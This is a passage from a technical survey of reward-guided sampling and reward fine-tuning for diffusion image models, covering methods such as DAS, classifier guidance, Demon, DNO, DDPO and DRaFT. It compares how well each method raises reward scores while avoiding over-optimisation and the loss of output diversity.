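Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization*, tackle the problem with a form of particle resampling called DAS (Diffusion Alignment as Sampling). DAS aims at the tilted target but introduces the reward gradually, which statisticians call tempering. At noise level t, the particles aim at the distribution

π_t(x_t) ∝ p_t(x_t) exp(λ_t r(x̂_0)/α)

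Here p_t is the model's own distribution of intermediate states and x̂_0 is the one-step prediction. The factor λ_t rises from 0 at the starting noise to 1 near the end. With the recommended setting and 100 denoising steps, it is about 0.08 after 10 steps and 0.49 after 50, and it reaches 1 after about 90. This gives the unreliable early predictions little influence. Each step works as follows:

1. Move every particle with an ordinary noisy denoising step, shifted in the direction that increases the predicted reward.
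2. Multiply its weight by exp(gain/α), where the gain is the rise in λ_t r(x̂_0).
3. Multiply the weight again by the probability of the move under the original model, divided by its probability under the shifted step. This corrects for the shift by favouring moves that the original model was likely to make.
4. Resample if the effective sample size has fallen below a threshold.

The shift requires a differentiable reward. For other rewards, such as JPEG file size, DAS first trains a differentiable approximation.

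Like other forms of particle resampling, DAS approaches the tilted target as the number of particles grows. Kim and colleagues prove this assuming that the rewards, their gradients and the intermediate states are bounded. Gaussian noise makes the intermediate states unbounded, but cutting off its extreme tails would make no practical difference. They also prove that, with many particles, tempering never increases an upper bound on the error, though the error itself may not fall.

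In the main experiments, DAS steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 toward a high aesthetic score or PickScore, usually with 16 particles. The held-out metrics were HPSv2 and ImageReward. DAS matched or beat fine-tuned models on the optimised reward. Its held-out scores and diversity were similar to those of gradient-guidance methods, which raised the reward much less.

An ablation suggests that tempering helps limit over-optimisation. Without it, particle resampling over-optimised the aesthetic score even with 32 particles, and ImageReward was low. Adding tempering produced high scores on both with only four or eight particles. In another test, with PickScore as the reward and up to 128 particles, DAS scored higher than best-of-N and untempered resampling on both PickScore and HPSv2.

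Another experiment allowed only 1,024 queries to the aesthetic scorer. The program learned an approximate scorer from the answers and optimised that. The comparison was with SEIKO, which fine-tunes the diffusion model on the approximate scorer:

| Method | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Visual distance between images (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEIKO | 6.88 | 25 | −0.31 | 0.51 |
| DAS | 6.77 | 28 | 1.25 | 0.66 |

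DAS scored 0.11 points lower on aesthetics but much better on everything else. Under ImageReward's preference formula, its 1.56-point lead means people would prefer its images about 83% of the time.

The guarantee about the tilted target doesn't explain these results. For the aesthetic score, Kim and colleagues set α to 0.01, so one extra point multiplies an image's weight by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. That is enough to offset the image being 10⁴³ times rarer under the original model, so sampling the exact target would be very close to pure maximisation. Untempered resampling has the same target, and it over-optimised. The gradual introduction of the reward and the small number of particles probably limited over-optimisation, so more particles could eventually make it worse.

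### Trust regions

A trust region limits how far a method can move in one update. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to particle resampling. The method keeps the diffusion model fixed and trains a small additional network to steer the denoising steps. In each round, it generates particles, weights their paths toward the tilted target and trains the network to make the heavily weighted paths more likely.

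To keep the change small, the method raises the weights to a power between 0 and 1, chosen so that the KL divergence of the reweighted distribution from the current one stays within a set limit. For example, weights of 1, 10 and 100 give the best path 90% of the total, but raising them to the power 0.5 reduces its share to 71%.

The limit applies to each round and measures distance from the current steered sampler, so the total distance from the original model can keep growing. The results with Stable Diffusion 1.5 don't show that the method reduces over-optimisation. ImageReward was the reward, and the other two columns are held-out metrics:

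| Method | ImageReward | GenEval | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.233 | 0.428 | 0.246 |
| Best-of-8 | 0.945 | 0.670 | 0.276 |
| Feynman–Kac steering, 8 particles | 0.930 | 0.630 | 0.270 |
| Trust region, 8 particles in total | 0.979 | 0.601 | 0.270 |

The trust-region method had the highest ImageReward but did worse than best-of-8 on both held-out metrics. All the methods still improved on ordinary sampling. In a text experiment by Wang and colleagues, the text was more fluent but less varied than with Feynman–Kac steering. The share of distinct three-word sequences fell from 0.888 to 0.833.

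Schweiger and colleagues use "trust region" in a different sense, to mean a box around one of the best starting noises their search has found so far. A box grows after repeated successes, shrinks after repeated failures and moves when the search finds better noises. This controls the size of the mutations but doesn't limit the total distance from the model. With the same number of function evaluations on Stable Diffusion 1.5, their search reached an ImageReward of 1.62, compared with 1.51 for DAS and 1.44 for random search. ImageReward was also the reward being optimised, so the comparison doesn't test for over-optimisation.

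### Stopping early

The simplest way to limit the departure from the model is to stop sooner, with a smaller N in best-of-N or fewer generations in an evolutionary search. In Gao and colleagues' language-model experiments, stopping early worked about as well as penalising divergence.

Training diffusion models also suggests that the damage often comes late. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) reports that its training method largely avoided reward hacking while the aesthetic score was below 7, with minor degradation above that. Kim and colleagues found that one of their fine-tuning baselines usually produced unrecognisable images by the end of training, so they used earlier versions for the comparison. But a fixed score is a poor stopping rule because ordinary images from different models have different scores to begin with.

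A better rule is to save the best sample from each generation, score these samples on a held-out metric and return the one that scores highest. This requires no extra calls to the diffusion network. But because the held-out metric was used to choose the output, a fair final evaluation needs a different metric. If no trustworthy second metric exists, best-of-N with a modest N is safer, because its limit on rare outputs holds however bad the reward is.

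## Comparison with classifier guidance

Evolutionary search finds which changes help by scoring several candidates. If the reward is differentiable, a program can instead calculate its gradient, the direction of change that raises the reward fastest. Classifier guidance uses this gradient at each denoising step. The two approaches are closely related because a small population can estimate the same gradient from scores alone.

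### Deriving the gradient step

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, wanted a diffusion model to generate images of a chosen class y, such as corgis. They trained a separate classifier on noisy images, so that it could estimate p(y | x_t), the probability of the class given an intermediate state. Bayes' rule then gives the denoising step for that class:

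p(x_{t−1} | x_t, y) ∝ p_model(x_{t−1} | x_t) p(y | x_{t−1})

An ordinary noisy step draws x_{t−1} from a Gaussian with some mean μ and variance s_t². If the step is small, the logarithm of the classifier's probability is almost linear over the likely next states:

log p(y | x_{t−1}) ≈ log p(y | μ) + g · (x_{t−1} − μ)

Here g is the gradient at μ. Adding this to the logarithm of the Gaussian, −|x_{t−1} − μ|² / (2s_t²), and completing the square gives

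−|x_{t−1} − μ − s_t² g|² / (2s_t²) + constant

The guided step is therefore a Gaussian with the same variance and a mean of μ + s_t² g. With a deterministic sampler, s_t is zero and the mean does not shift, so Dhariwal and Nichol instead change the noise estimate from ε_θ to ε_θ − σ_t ∇ log p(y | x_t).

In the first tests on ImageNet, the classifier gave the finished images about a 50% probability of being in the right class, but the images didn't look like that class. Multiplying the gradient by a guidance scale w of 10 fixed this. The results below are for 256 × 256 images. Precision measures how realistic the images are, and recall measures how much of the variety in real photographs they cover.

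| Model and guidance scale | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional, no guidance | 26.21 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Unconditional, w = 1 | 33.03 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Unconditional, w = 10 | 12.00 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Trained on class labels, no guidance | 10.94 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Trained on class labels, w = 1 | 4.59 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
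| Trained on class labels, w = 10 | 9.11 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

Strong guidance reduces diversity, much as strong selection does. In the last two rows, FID gets worse while the Inception Score keeps rising. Ma and colleagues found the same pattern when they searched for images with high classifier confidence.

Multiplying the gradient by w amounts to replacing p(y | x) with p(y | x)^w. For finished images, this gives the tilted target with log p(y | x_0) as the reward and α = 1/w. A perfect classifier's log-probability is exactly the soft value of an intermediate state at w = 1, but not at higher scales. Suppose a state leads half the time to an image that certainly belongs to the class and half the time to one that certainly doesn't. At w = 10, its correct weight is the average of 1¹⁰ and 0¹⁰, which is 0.5, but guidance gives it 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Strong guidance therefore steers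 sampling away from states with uncertain outcomes far more than the tilted target requires.

### Replacing the classifier with a reward

Most rewards apply only to finished samples, and training a new version of each for noisy inputs would be laborious. The usual shortcut is to score the one-step prediction x̂_0 and use the gradient of that score with respect to x_t:

ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t) − (σ_t / α) ∇ r(x̂_0(x_t))

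Plain guidance works with any differentiable reward and needs no further training. But the diffusion network produces the predicted sample x̂_0, so the program must backpropagate through that network as well as through the reward. Plain guidance also has the same problem with blurred predictions. DAS, the particle method of Kim and colleagues, uses a similar shift but then reweights the particles to correct for the shift's errors, which plain guidance does not do.

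Classifier-free guidance has a similar name but uses no reward. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train one model to estimate the noise both with and without the condition y, then exaggerate the difference:

ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t) + w (ε_θ(x_t, y) − ε_θ(x_t))

Classifier-free guidance makes an image follow its prompt more closely but requires two network evaluations per step. It can only strengthen the effect of conditions that the model saw in training, so it can't steer samples toward a small file size or a low simulated force. A reward search can run on top of it.

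### Estimating the same step with a population

*Evolvable Conditional Diffusion* (Wei, Ooi and colleagues, 2025) steers each denoising step without differentiating the reward. It draws N candidates x_i from the step's Gaussian, scores each with a fitness function f, and moves the mean toward the better ones.

The derivation starts from the average fitness of the candidates, J(μ) = E[f(x)], where x has mean μ and variance s_t². Moving μ changes only how probable each candidate is, so the derivative falls on the Gaussian density and not on f. This gives the same slope formula as in the evolution strategies described earlier:

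∇J(μ) = E[f(x)(x − μ)] / s_t²

Wei and colleagues use the natural gradient, which measures the size of a move by how much it changes the distribution. Here that means multiplying by s_t², which cancels the denominator. The shift is then the average of fitness times displacement:

shift = w × (1/N) Σ f(x_i)(x_i − μ)

When the noise is small, f(x) ≈ f(μ) + (x − μ) · ∇f(μ). The constant f(μ) contributes nothing, because the displacements average to zero. The linear term averages to s_t² ∇f(μ), so the shift approaches w s_t² ∇f(μ), which is the step that classifier guidance takes. For example, let f(x) = 3x in one dimension, with candidates at 0.1 and −0.1 around a mean of 0. Fitness times displacement is 0.03 for both candidates, which equals the variance of 0.01 times the slope of 3.

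In practice, Wei and colleagues replace the fitness values with ranks so that one extreme score can't dominate. This keeps the direction of the step roughly the same, but its size no longer depends on how much the fitness values differ. The mean moves just as far when the candidates' scores differ by 0.001 as when they differ by 1, and w no longer corresponds to a value of α.

### Noise in high dimensions

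Each score is a single number, while the gradient has d components, as many as the sample. If the reward is linear near μ and the program first subtracts the average score, each displacement has one useful component, along the gradient, and d − 1 irrelevant ones that cancel only slowly as N grows. The random part of the estimated shift is about √((d − 1)/N) times as long as the useful part.

Wei and colleagues' experiments used 30 candidates per step for designs with 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. The random part is then about 12 times as long as the useful part, and making them equal would take around 4,100 candidates per step. Gradient guidance gets all 4,096 components from one backward pass.

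Wei and colleagues reply that the number of dimensions that affect the reward is often small. This is partly right. Movement in irrelevant directions doesn't lower the reward, so the average improvement per step doesn't depend on d. The random part of each step also points in a different direction, so over many steps it grows more slowly than the useful part. But it still adds noise to the sample, which the diffusion model has to remove.

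### Fluid channels and metasurfaces

Wei and colleagues' first task was to design fluid channels with a small pressure drop, which saves pumping energy. They guided the last 50 of 100 denoising steps. Each of the 1,000 guided designs had a lower pressure drop than its unguided counterpart, and a larger guidance scale lowered it further. In one example, the guided design had a wider outlet. Guiding only the last 10 steps, with a larger scale, also helped.

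The other task was to design a metasurface, a patterned surface that transmits some radio frequencies better than others. Fitness measured how closely the design's transmission matched a target curve. Every guided design again beat its unguided counterpart, and the median error was about 0.1 on a curve that peaks at 1.

These results show that the method can raise a score without gradients, but not that it works with the slow simulators it is meant for. In both tasks, a trained regression model computed the fitness in place of the simulator. Each design takes 30 × 50 = 1,500 fitness evaluations, which would take 25 hours with a simulator that needs one minute per evaluation. Wei and colleagues also don't compare the method with ordinary gradient guidance or with best-of-N. Because a search can exploit errors in a regression model, the guided designs need checking in a real simulator.

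### Demon and weighted noise

Yeh, Lee and Chen (2024), in *Training-Free Diffusion Model Alignment with Sampling Demons*, leave the mean alone and choose the noise that the sampler adds. At each denoising step, their method, Demon, works as follows:

1. Draw K noise arrays and take the step with each.
2. Finish each result with a fast deterministic sampler and score the finished image.
3. Combine the K arrays into one, using weights that depend on the scores.
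4. Rescale the combined array to the normal length and take the real step with it.

Tanh Demon, the better of Demon's two versions, gives each noise array the weight tanh((R − R̄)/τ), where R is the array's score, R̄ is the average score and τ is usually the standard deviation of the scores. Arrays with below-average scores get negative weights, which reverse them. Yeh and colleagues show that, over a small step, the change in expected reward is proportional to the component of the noise along the reward's gradient, so reversing a harmful noise array makes it helpful. The other version, Boltzmann Demon, uses only positive weights, proportional to exp(R/τ). When τ is close to zero, it keeps only the best array, as SVDD does by default with its candidate states.

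Combining noise arrays can raise the reward more than choosing the best one. The component of an ordinary noise array along the gradient has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For the best of 16 arrays, this component averages about 1.8. If the linear approximation holds, it averages almost √16 = 4 for the tanh combination, because every array contributes information. The rest of the combined array is still random, but this is harmless because it replaces noise that the sampler would have added anyway. With 16 arrays at each of 64 steps, the average aesthetic score on Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 7.55 for Tanh Demon and 7.11 for Boltzmann Demon with τ near zero. On SDXL, the scores were 7.84 and 7.50.

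Finishing every candidate avoids blurred predictions but takes many function evaluations. The 64-step setting makes 1,024 reward calls, each after a 20-step sampler that evaluates the network about twice per step, or roughly 40,000 function evaluations in total. A faster variant uses a consistency model, a network trained to finish an image in one step. It reached 7.27 in five minutes on one graphics card, compared with 6.72 for the standard version. Best-of-N levelled off at about 6.5 after more than ten minutes.

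Demon also works with rewards that cannot be differentiated. Yeh and colleagues asked commercial vision-language models to sort the candidates into better and worse halves, and in another test one of the researchers picked a favourite image at each step.

In *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search*, Ramesh and Mardani (2025) choose each step's noise by hill climbing. They try several small changes to the current noise along with a few fresh noise arrays, score the one-step prediction from each, move to the best and repeat. They report that this method outperforms best-of-N and matches or exceeds a full tree search over a fixed set of noises.

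### Adversarial features

Neural scorers can respond strongly to patterns that people barely notice. A gradient-based adversarial attack exploits this by using a classifier's gradient to find a tiny change to the input that alters the classifier's output. Ho and Salimans point out that classifier guidance can be interpreted as such an attack, since it also follows a classifier's gradient.

A population is less easily misled than classifier guidance by very fine patterns in the reward. Consider the reward f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(100x). The sine term changes the reward by at most 0.1, but it contributes 10 of the slope of 11 at x = 0. For any smooth reward, the expected value of the population estimate is s_t² times the average slope over all the places where candidates might fall. With a noise level of s_t = 0.05, the average slope in this example is 1.00, so the sine term has almost no effect.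 With s_t = 0.01, the average slope is still about 7. Since s_t usually shrinks toward the end of denoising, this protection is weakest when the fine detail forms. It also doesn't protect against broad errors, such as a scorer that gives higher rewards to images with the wrong number of dogs.

Yeh and colleagues compared Demon with two gradient methods. Universal guidance uses the gradient of the score for the one-step prediction, and DOODL backpropagates through the whole sampling process to adjust the starting noise.

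| Method and reward | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | HPSv2 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 5.34 | 0.00 | 21.6 | 5 seconds |
| Tanh Demon, aesthetic score | 7.35 | −0.03 | 25.7 | 18 minutes |
| DOODL, aesthetic score | 5.59 | −0.68 | 22.1 | 18 minutes |
| Universal guidance, CLIP | 4.11 | −1.81 | 17.3 | 55 minutes |

Demon raised the reward it optimised by 2 points and HPSv2 by about 4, while ImageReward fell by 0.03. DOODL raised the reward it optimised by 0.25 and lowered ImageReward by 0.68. Universal guidance did worse than ordinary sampling on all three measures. Yeh and colleagues say Demon resists reward hacking because it does not use backpropagation. Poor settings could also explain much of the gap, because DOODL did about as well as Demon in their separate test on animal prompts.

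### Direct noise optimisation

Direct noise optimisation (DNO) also uses gradients, but it improves the starting noise over many complete runs. If F is the deterministic sampler that turns starting noise into a finished image, each update is

x_T ← x_T + η ∇ r(F(x_T))

where η is the step size. The gradient must pass back through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* adds a penalty on improbable noise to keep the samples within the model's distribution, and extends the method to rewards without gradients.

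Jajal and colleagues, who evolve the starting noise, measured the difference on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their evolutionary methods used 55% to 76% less memory than DNO and were 72% to 80% faster. With batches of 16 or more, DNO ran out of memory on a graphics card with 80 GB. The timing test measured single search steps, so it doesn't show how long each method takes to reach a given reward. Another test gave the methods roughly similar running times on the Open Image Preferences prompts:

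| Method | Best ImageReward | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DNO | 1.26 | 1,270 |
| CoSyNE, population of 10 | 1.57 | 814 |
| CoSyNE, population of 16 | 1.78 | 1,119 |
| SNES, population of 16 | 1.74 | 1,485 |

CoSyNE led DNO by 0.52 here. Its lead was about 0.9 after 15 search steps, but that shorter test was a much less even comparison because DNO refined a single image while CoSyNE evolved a population.

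Jajal and colleagues nevertheless expect methods with access to the model's internals to reach higher rewards in long runs. This is plausible for DNO, since each backward pass shows how to adjust all 16,384 numbers in the starting noise, whereas a score shows only how good one candidate was. Evolution has an early advantage because it tries many unrelated noises, while DNO may use its whole budget improving an unpromising one. If the reward is differentiable, it would be sensible to search broadly with evolution first and then refine the best candidate with gradients.

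### Learned gradients for black-box rewards

When each reward call is a slow simulation, the number of calls matters more than memory. The figures below are for typical settings in the experiments:

| Method | Needs the reward's gradient | Backpropagates through the diffusion network | Reward calls per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-gradient guidance | Yes | Yes | One per guided step |
| DNO | Usually | Yes, through every step | One per update, often over 100 |
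| Evolvable Conditional Diffusion | No | No | 1,500 |
| Tanh Demon | No | No | 256 to 1,024 |
| CoSyNE, 15 search steps | No | No | 360 |
| BREAD | No | Yes | About 50 |

BREAD, introduced by Hu, Sonker and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Black-Box Optimization via Guidance Sampling of Diffusion Models*, learns a differentiable substitute for the reward as it goes. The substitute is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a sample's reward from the rewards of similar samples and also estimates its own uncertainty. After scoring 20 ordinary samples, BREAD repeats these steps:

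1. Fit the Gaussian process to all the scores so far.
2. Generate a sample, guiding each denoising step with the gradient of m(x̂_0) + λu(x̂_0), where m is the predicted reward and u is the uncertainty.
3. Call the real reward on the finished sample and add the result to the data.

The uncertainty term steers some samples toward unfamiliar regions, where evaluating the reward gives the model the most information. Another version guides samples toward a chosen reward value instead.

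Hu and colleagues bound the distance between that version's samples and its target distribution by a sum of five errors, which come from the learned reward, the starting distribution, the diffusion network, the finite step size and the one-step prediction. More reward calls reduce only the error from the learned reward.

For one prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.5, guidance with the exact gradient raised ImageReward from 0.31 for an unguided image to 1.61, and BREAD reached 1.75 in its eleventh round, after about 30 reward calls in total. Hu and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable across ten trials. BREAD also improved simulated docking scores for two proteins, where no exact gradient was available, and did better than guidance from a small neural network trained on the same scores. These results weaken Wei and colleagues' objection that a substitute model often needs thousands of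 scored examples. BREAD needs far fewer because it collects them along the path of its search and compares samples through a compact learned representation. Hu and colleagues didn't test BREAD against an evolutionary search.

Repeated calls to the real reward also give some protection against adversarial features. If guidance exploits an error in the Gaussian process, the next call returns a lower score than predicted, which corrects the model. This doesn't correct errors in the reward itself. In Hu and colleagues' nuclear fusion task, the reward was the share of time that a simulated plasma spent in a desirable state, as judged by a trained detector. BREAD performed as well as guidance that used exact gradients, but the detector was right only 72% of the time on simulated runs, so some of the improvement may not be real.

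## Comparison with reward fine-tuning

Reward fine-tuning changes the model's weights in advance so that ordinary sampling gives higher rewards, whereas evolutionary search and classifier guidance repeat their computation for every prompt. Fine-tuning can use reinforcement learning, which needs only reward scores, as evolutionary search does, or it can backpropagate the reward through the sampler, which requires the reward's gradient.

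### Reinforcement learning over denoising steps

Black and colleagues introduced denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), which maximises the average reward of the model's samples:

J(θ) = E[r(x_0)]

Here θ stands for the weights. Standard reinforcement learning would raise the probability of high-scoring images, but the probability of a finished image under a diffusion model is impractical to compute. DDPO therefore treats each denoising step as a separate decision. A noisy step draws x_{t−1} from a Gaussian, so its probability has a simple formula, and the gradient is

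∇J(θ) = E[ r(x_0) Σ_t ∇ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) ]

In each round, DDPO generates a batch of images, scores them and changes the model's weights to make the denoising steps that produced high-scoring images more likely. An evolution strategy estimates its gradient in the same way, but uses it to move a distribution of starting noise. DDPO needs a sampler with random steps, because a deterministic step has only one possible outcome and training can't make that outcome more or less likely.

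To use one batch of samples for several updates, DDPO multiplies each term of the gradient by the ratio of the denoising step's new probability to its old one, and limits the effect of this ratio. This keeps each update small but doesn't limit how far the model can move from the original over many updates.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which came from work on language models, draws several samples for the same prompt and compares them with one another. It replaces each reward r_i with

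A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 3 become −0.82, −0.82, 0 and 1.63, so training makes the first two samples less likely and the last one more likely. Dividing by the standard deviation makes tiny differences in reward count as much as large ones, as they do in tournament selection. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO apply this method to image generators.

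### Backpropagating the reward

Direct reward fine-tuning (DRaFT), the method in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, maximises

J(θ) = E[r(F_θ(x_T))]

where F_θ is the whole sampling process. The aim is again the highest average reward, but the program follows the reward's gradient back through the denoising steps to the weights. Direct noise optimisation follows the same path back to the starting noise.

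In DRaFT, backpropagating through all 50 sampling steps worked poorly because the gradients became very large. Backpropagating through only the last step gave the highest reward for a given amount of computation, and the new weights still changed the earlier steps. When optimising the aesthetic score, DRaFT was more than 200 times faster than the reinforcement learning method of Black and colleagues.

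DRaFT saves memory with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A layer that originally computed Wx now computes Wx + BAx, where W stays fixed and training changes only the much smaller matrices B and A.

### Where the KL penalty enters

Neither objective includes a penalty for leaving the original model, so both have the same optimum as the tilted target with α = 0, which is to produce only the highest-scoring outputs. A program can add a penalty at every denoising step:

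J(θ) = E[ r(x_0) − α Σ_t KL(p_θ(· | x_t) ‖ p_model(· | x_t)) ]

If the two models use the same noise variance s_t², each KL term is the squared distance between their predicted means, divided by 2s_t². The terms add up to the divergence between complete denoising paths, which is at least as large as the divergence between the finished images. Flow-GRPO uses this kind of penalty.

Even perfect training on this objective would not reach the tilted target exactly, because that would also require reweighting the starting noise, and sampling still begins from ordinary noise. The difference is small if the sampler adds enough fresh noise that the starting noise has almost no effect on the final sample.

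### Why training can narrow the outputs

Suppose images with a dog on the left earn the same reward as images with a dog on the right. Every mixture of the two has the same average reward, so without a penalty, nothing corrects the model if chance updates favour one side. If images with the dog on the left score even slightly higher, the model with the highest average reward produces only those.

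A KL penalty makes the even mixture optimal, but it does little to recover a mode that has almost disappeared. As shown in the derivation of the tilted target, optimising the penalised objective minimises the reverse KL, KL(p ‖ p_tilt), which averages over the model's own samples. If the target is half left and half right but the model draws a right-hand dog only once in a million images, the reverse KL is just 0.69. The forward KL, which averages over the target, is 6.2 and grows without limit as the probability of drawing a right-hand dog approaches zero. A model that never draws a right-hand dog also has no samples from which to learn that such images score well. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) attributes mode collapse in reinforcement learning to this combination of reverse KL and training on the model's own samples.

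Narrowing can also spread from one prompt to another, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. A DRaFT model trained on 45 animal names applied the style it had learned to other subjects. Another, trained for longer on many more prompts and several rewards, sometimes produced detailed images when the prompt asked for a simple style.

### TDPO and the early diagnosis

*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on one reward and tracked its scores on others. With DDPO, updating the weights 100 times per round instead of twice raised the training reward faster but worsened over-optimisation. Among images with aesthetic scores of about 7, those from DDPO and from AlignProp, a backpropagation method similar to DRaFT, had very similar styles, backgrounds and sunlight.

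*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* proposed two causes of over-optimisation. The first was that DDPO rewards every denoising step based only on the finished image. The paper's method, temporal diffusion policy optimisation (TDPO), trains a small critic network to estimate a separate reward for each intermediate state. The second cause was that the critic overfits to its early training. Periodically resetting the critic's active neurons improved the held-out scores more than a KL penalty did, whereas resetting its inactive neurons made over-optimisation worse.

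Later tests were less favourable to TDPO. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, TDPO and DDPO reached similar aesthetic scores, 6.78 and 6.83. TDPO had the higher ImageReward, 0.51 against 0.27, but results varied too much between the three runs for the difference to mean much. Its images were less varied, with an average visual distance (LPIPS) of 0.39, against 0.48 for DDPO and 0.65 for the original model. *Explore or Converge?* likewise shows TDPO images that had lost diversity and drifted from their prompts. Checking a trained model on other rewards has proved more useful than TDPO itself.

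### Preference mode collapse

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, measured the loss of diversity in more detail. Preference mode collapse is their name for a model's convergence on a narrow range of high-scoring outputs. They fine-tuned Flux.1-dev on HPSv2.1, a preference score that favours smooth, glossy images, and tested it with 3,200 prompts covering four kinds of variety:

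- **Faces:** the average similarity between the identities of generated people, so lower is better.
- **Styles:** how much of the range of real paintings the images cover, relative to a reference set of real paintings.
- **Layouts:** one minus the average overlap between objects' positions in images made from the same prompt.
- **Tones:** the combined spread of saturation, brightness and contrast.

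| Model | HPSv2.1 | GenEval | Faces (lower is better) | Styles | Layouts | Tones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Flux.1-dev | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| DanceGRPO with D²-Align's correction | 0.319 | 0.641 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |

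Flow-GRPO had the highest reward and the least variety on all four measures. It lost three quarters of the original model's style coverage. ImageReward, a held-out metric, rose from 1.67 to 1.70, so checking it would not have revealed the loss of variety.

Most of these prompts ask for different faces, styles or lighting, so the low scores mean the model didn't follow instructions, a problem that users can't fix by drawing more samples. When 20 human evaluators picked the model that best showed the requested range of tones, they chose the original 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%.

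D²-Align, proposed by Chen and colleagues, corrects the reward before training the generator. It keeps the generator fixed and finds a shift in the reward model's text vectors that raises the scores of the generator's own images. It then trains the generator on the shifted reward. The shifted reward probably favours images like those the original generator makes, which would help explain why the trained generator's images stay varied.

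The same correction restored DanceGRPO's diversity, but it reduced the gain in HPSv2.1 from 0.051 to 0.009. Some of the recovery may therefore come from weaker optimisation, and a fair test would include an ordinary DanceGRPO run stopped at the same reward. The result for D²-Align is more convincing, because the method kept about two thirds of DanceGRPO's gain and scored higher than the original model on every diversity measure. However, Chen and colleagues designed both the method and the benchmark.

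### Which remedies work best

A KL penalty alone seems to do little to prevent reward hacking. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the penalty slows the rise in reward, but that runs with and without it show similar reward hacking once they reach the same reward. Lee and colleagues also found that adding a penalty left the aesthetic score and diversity almost unchanged after 400 rounds of DDPO. ImageReward was still only 0.47, compared with 0.90 for the original model.

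Stopping training early is simple, but *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that it leaves the causes of reward hacking in place. In the DRaFT experiments, it worked better to train fully and then multiply the LoRA correction by a number below 1, which moves the model partway back to the original.

Other remedies change the reward. Adding CLIP similarity to Flow-GRPO's reward raised GenEval from 0.517 to 0.636 and style coverage from 0.044 to 0.133, but both scores stayed below the original model's. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) smooths the reward model before taking its gradient, because reward models are least reliable where small changes alter the score sharply. The population estimates in the previous section have a similar smoothing effect.

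The best results come from correcting the reward, as D²-Align does, and from training on the results of a search, as Lee and colleagues do (described below). The two papers use different models and rewards, so their results can't show which approach is better. Neither fully solves reward hacking, which *PAST* (2026) still describes as unresolved in fine-tuned diffusion models.

### When training becomes cheaper than search

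In the tests by Jajal and colleagues, a 50-step CoSyNE search took 1,119 seconds per prompt on one A100 graphics card. A fine-tuning run of 100 GPU-hours takes 360,000 seconds, so it equals

360,000 / 1,119 ≈ 322 searched prompts

Fine-tuning takes less computation beyond 322 prompts, provided its images are good enough. Sampling from the trained model adds only about a second per image.

The break-even point depends heavily on the search and training methods. EvoSearch needed about 30 seconds per prompt to match GPT-4o's ImageReward, and at that speed 100 GPU-hours would cover 12,000 prompts. Training can also be much faster. Lee and colleagues measured 1.7 GPU-hours for DRaFT and 72 for DDPO, the time needed for about 5 and 232 CoSyNE searches. These comparisons are rough because the training times come from RTX 4090 cards and the models were trained on only 40 simple animal prompts. Developers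 may also need several training runs to find good settings.

For slow simulators, the number of reward calls matters more. DDPO needed about 50,000 calls to reach an aesthetic score of 7.4, while a 50-step CoSyNE search makes about 1,200. At one minute per call, 50,000 calls would take 35 days without parallel computing.

A fine-tuned model can serve any number of users without making them wait for a search, so fine-tuning suits a popular service with a stable reward. Search is better for producing a few valuable outputs, such as candidate drugs, or when the reward changes between requests, because a fine-tuned model needs more training whenever its reward changes.

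### Reversibility and where errors appear

Turning off a search restores ordinary sampling immediately. LoRA fine-tuning is almost as easy to undo, because removing the correction BA leaves the original weights. If training changes the weights directly, developers have to keep a copy of the original model to be able to undo it.

If a search fails on one prompt, the program can discard the resulting image, and outputs for other prompts are unaffected. Fine-tuning can alter every output, including those for prompts that never appeared in training, as happened with the DRaFT model's animal style. Search can still produce widespread errors. If a scorer rates glossy images higher, for example, searches may return glossy images for every prompt.

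Developers can test a fine-tuned model thoroughly before releasing it, whereas each new search can find a new way to exploit the reward. Keeping the original model available would let them compare it with the fine-tuned one on the same prompts and switch back if they find a problem.

### Searching with a fine-tuned model

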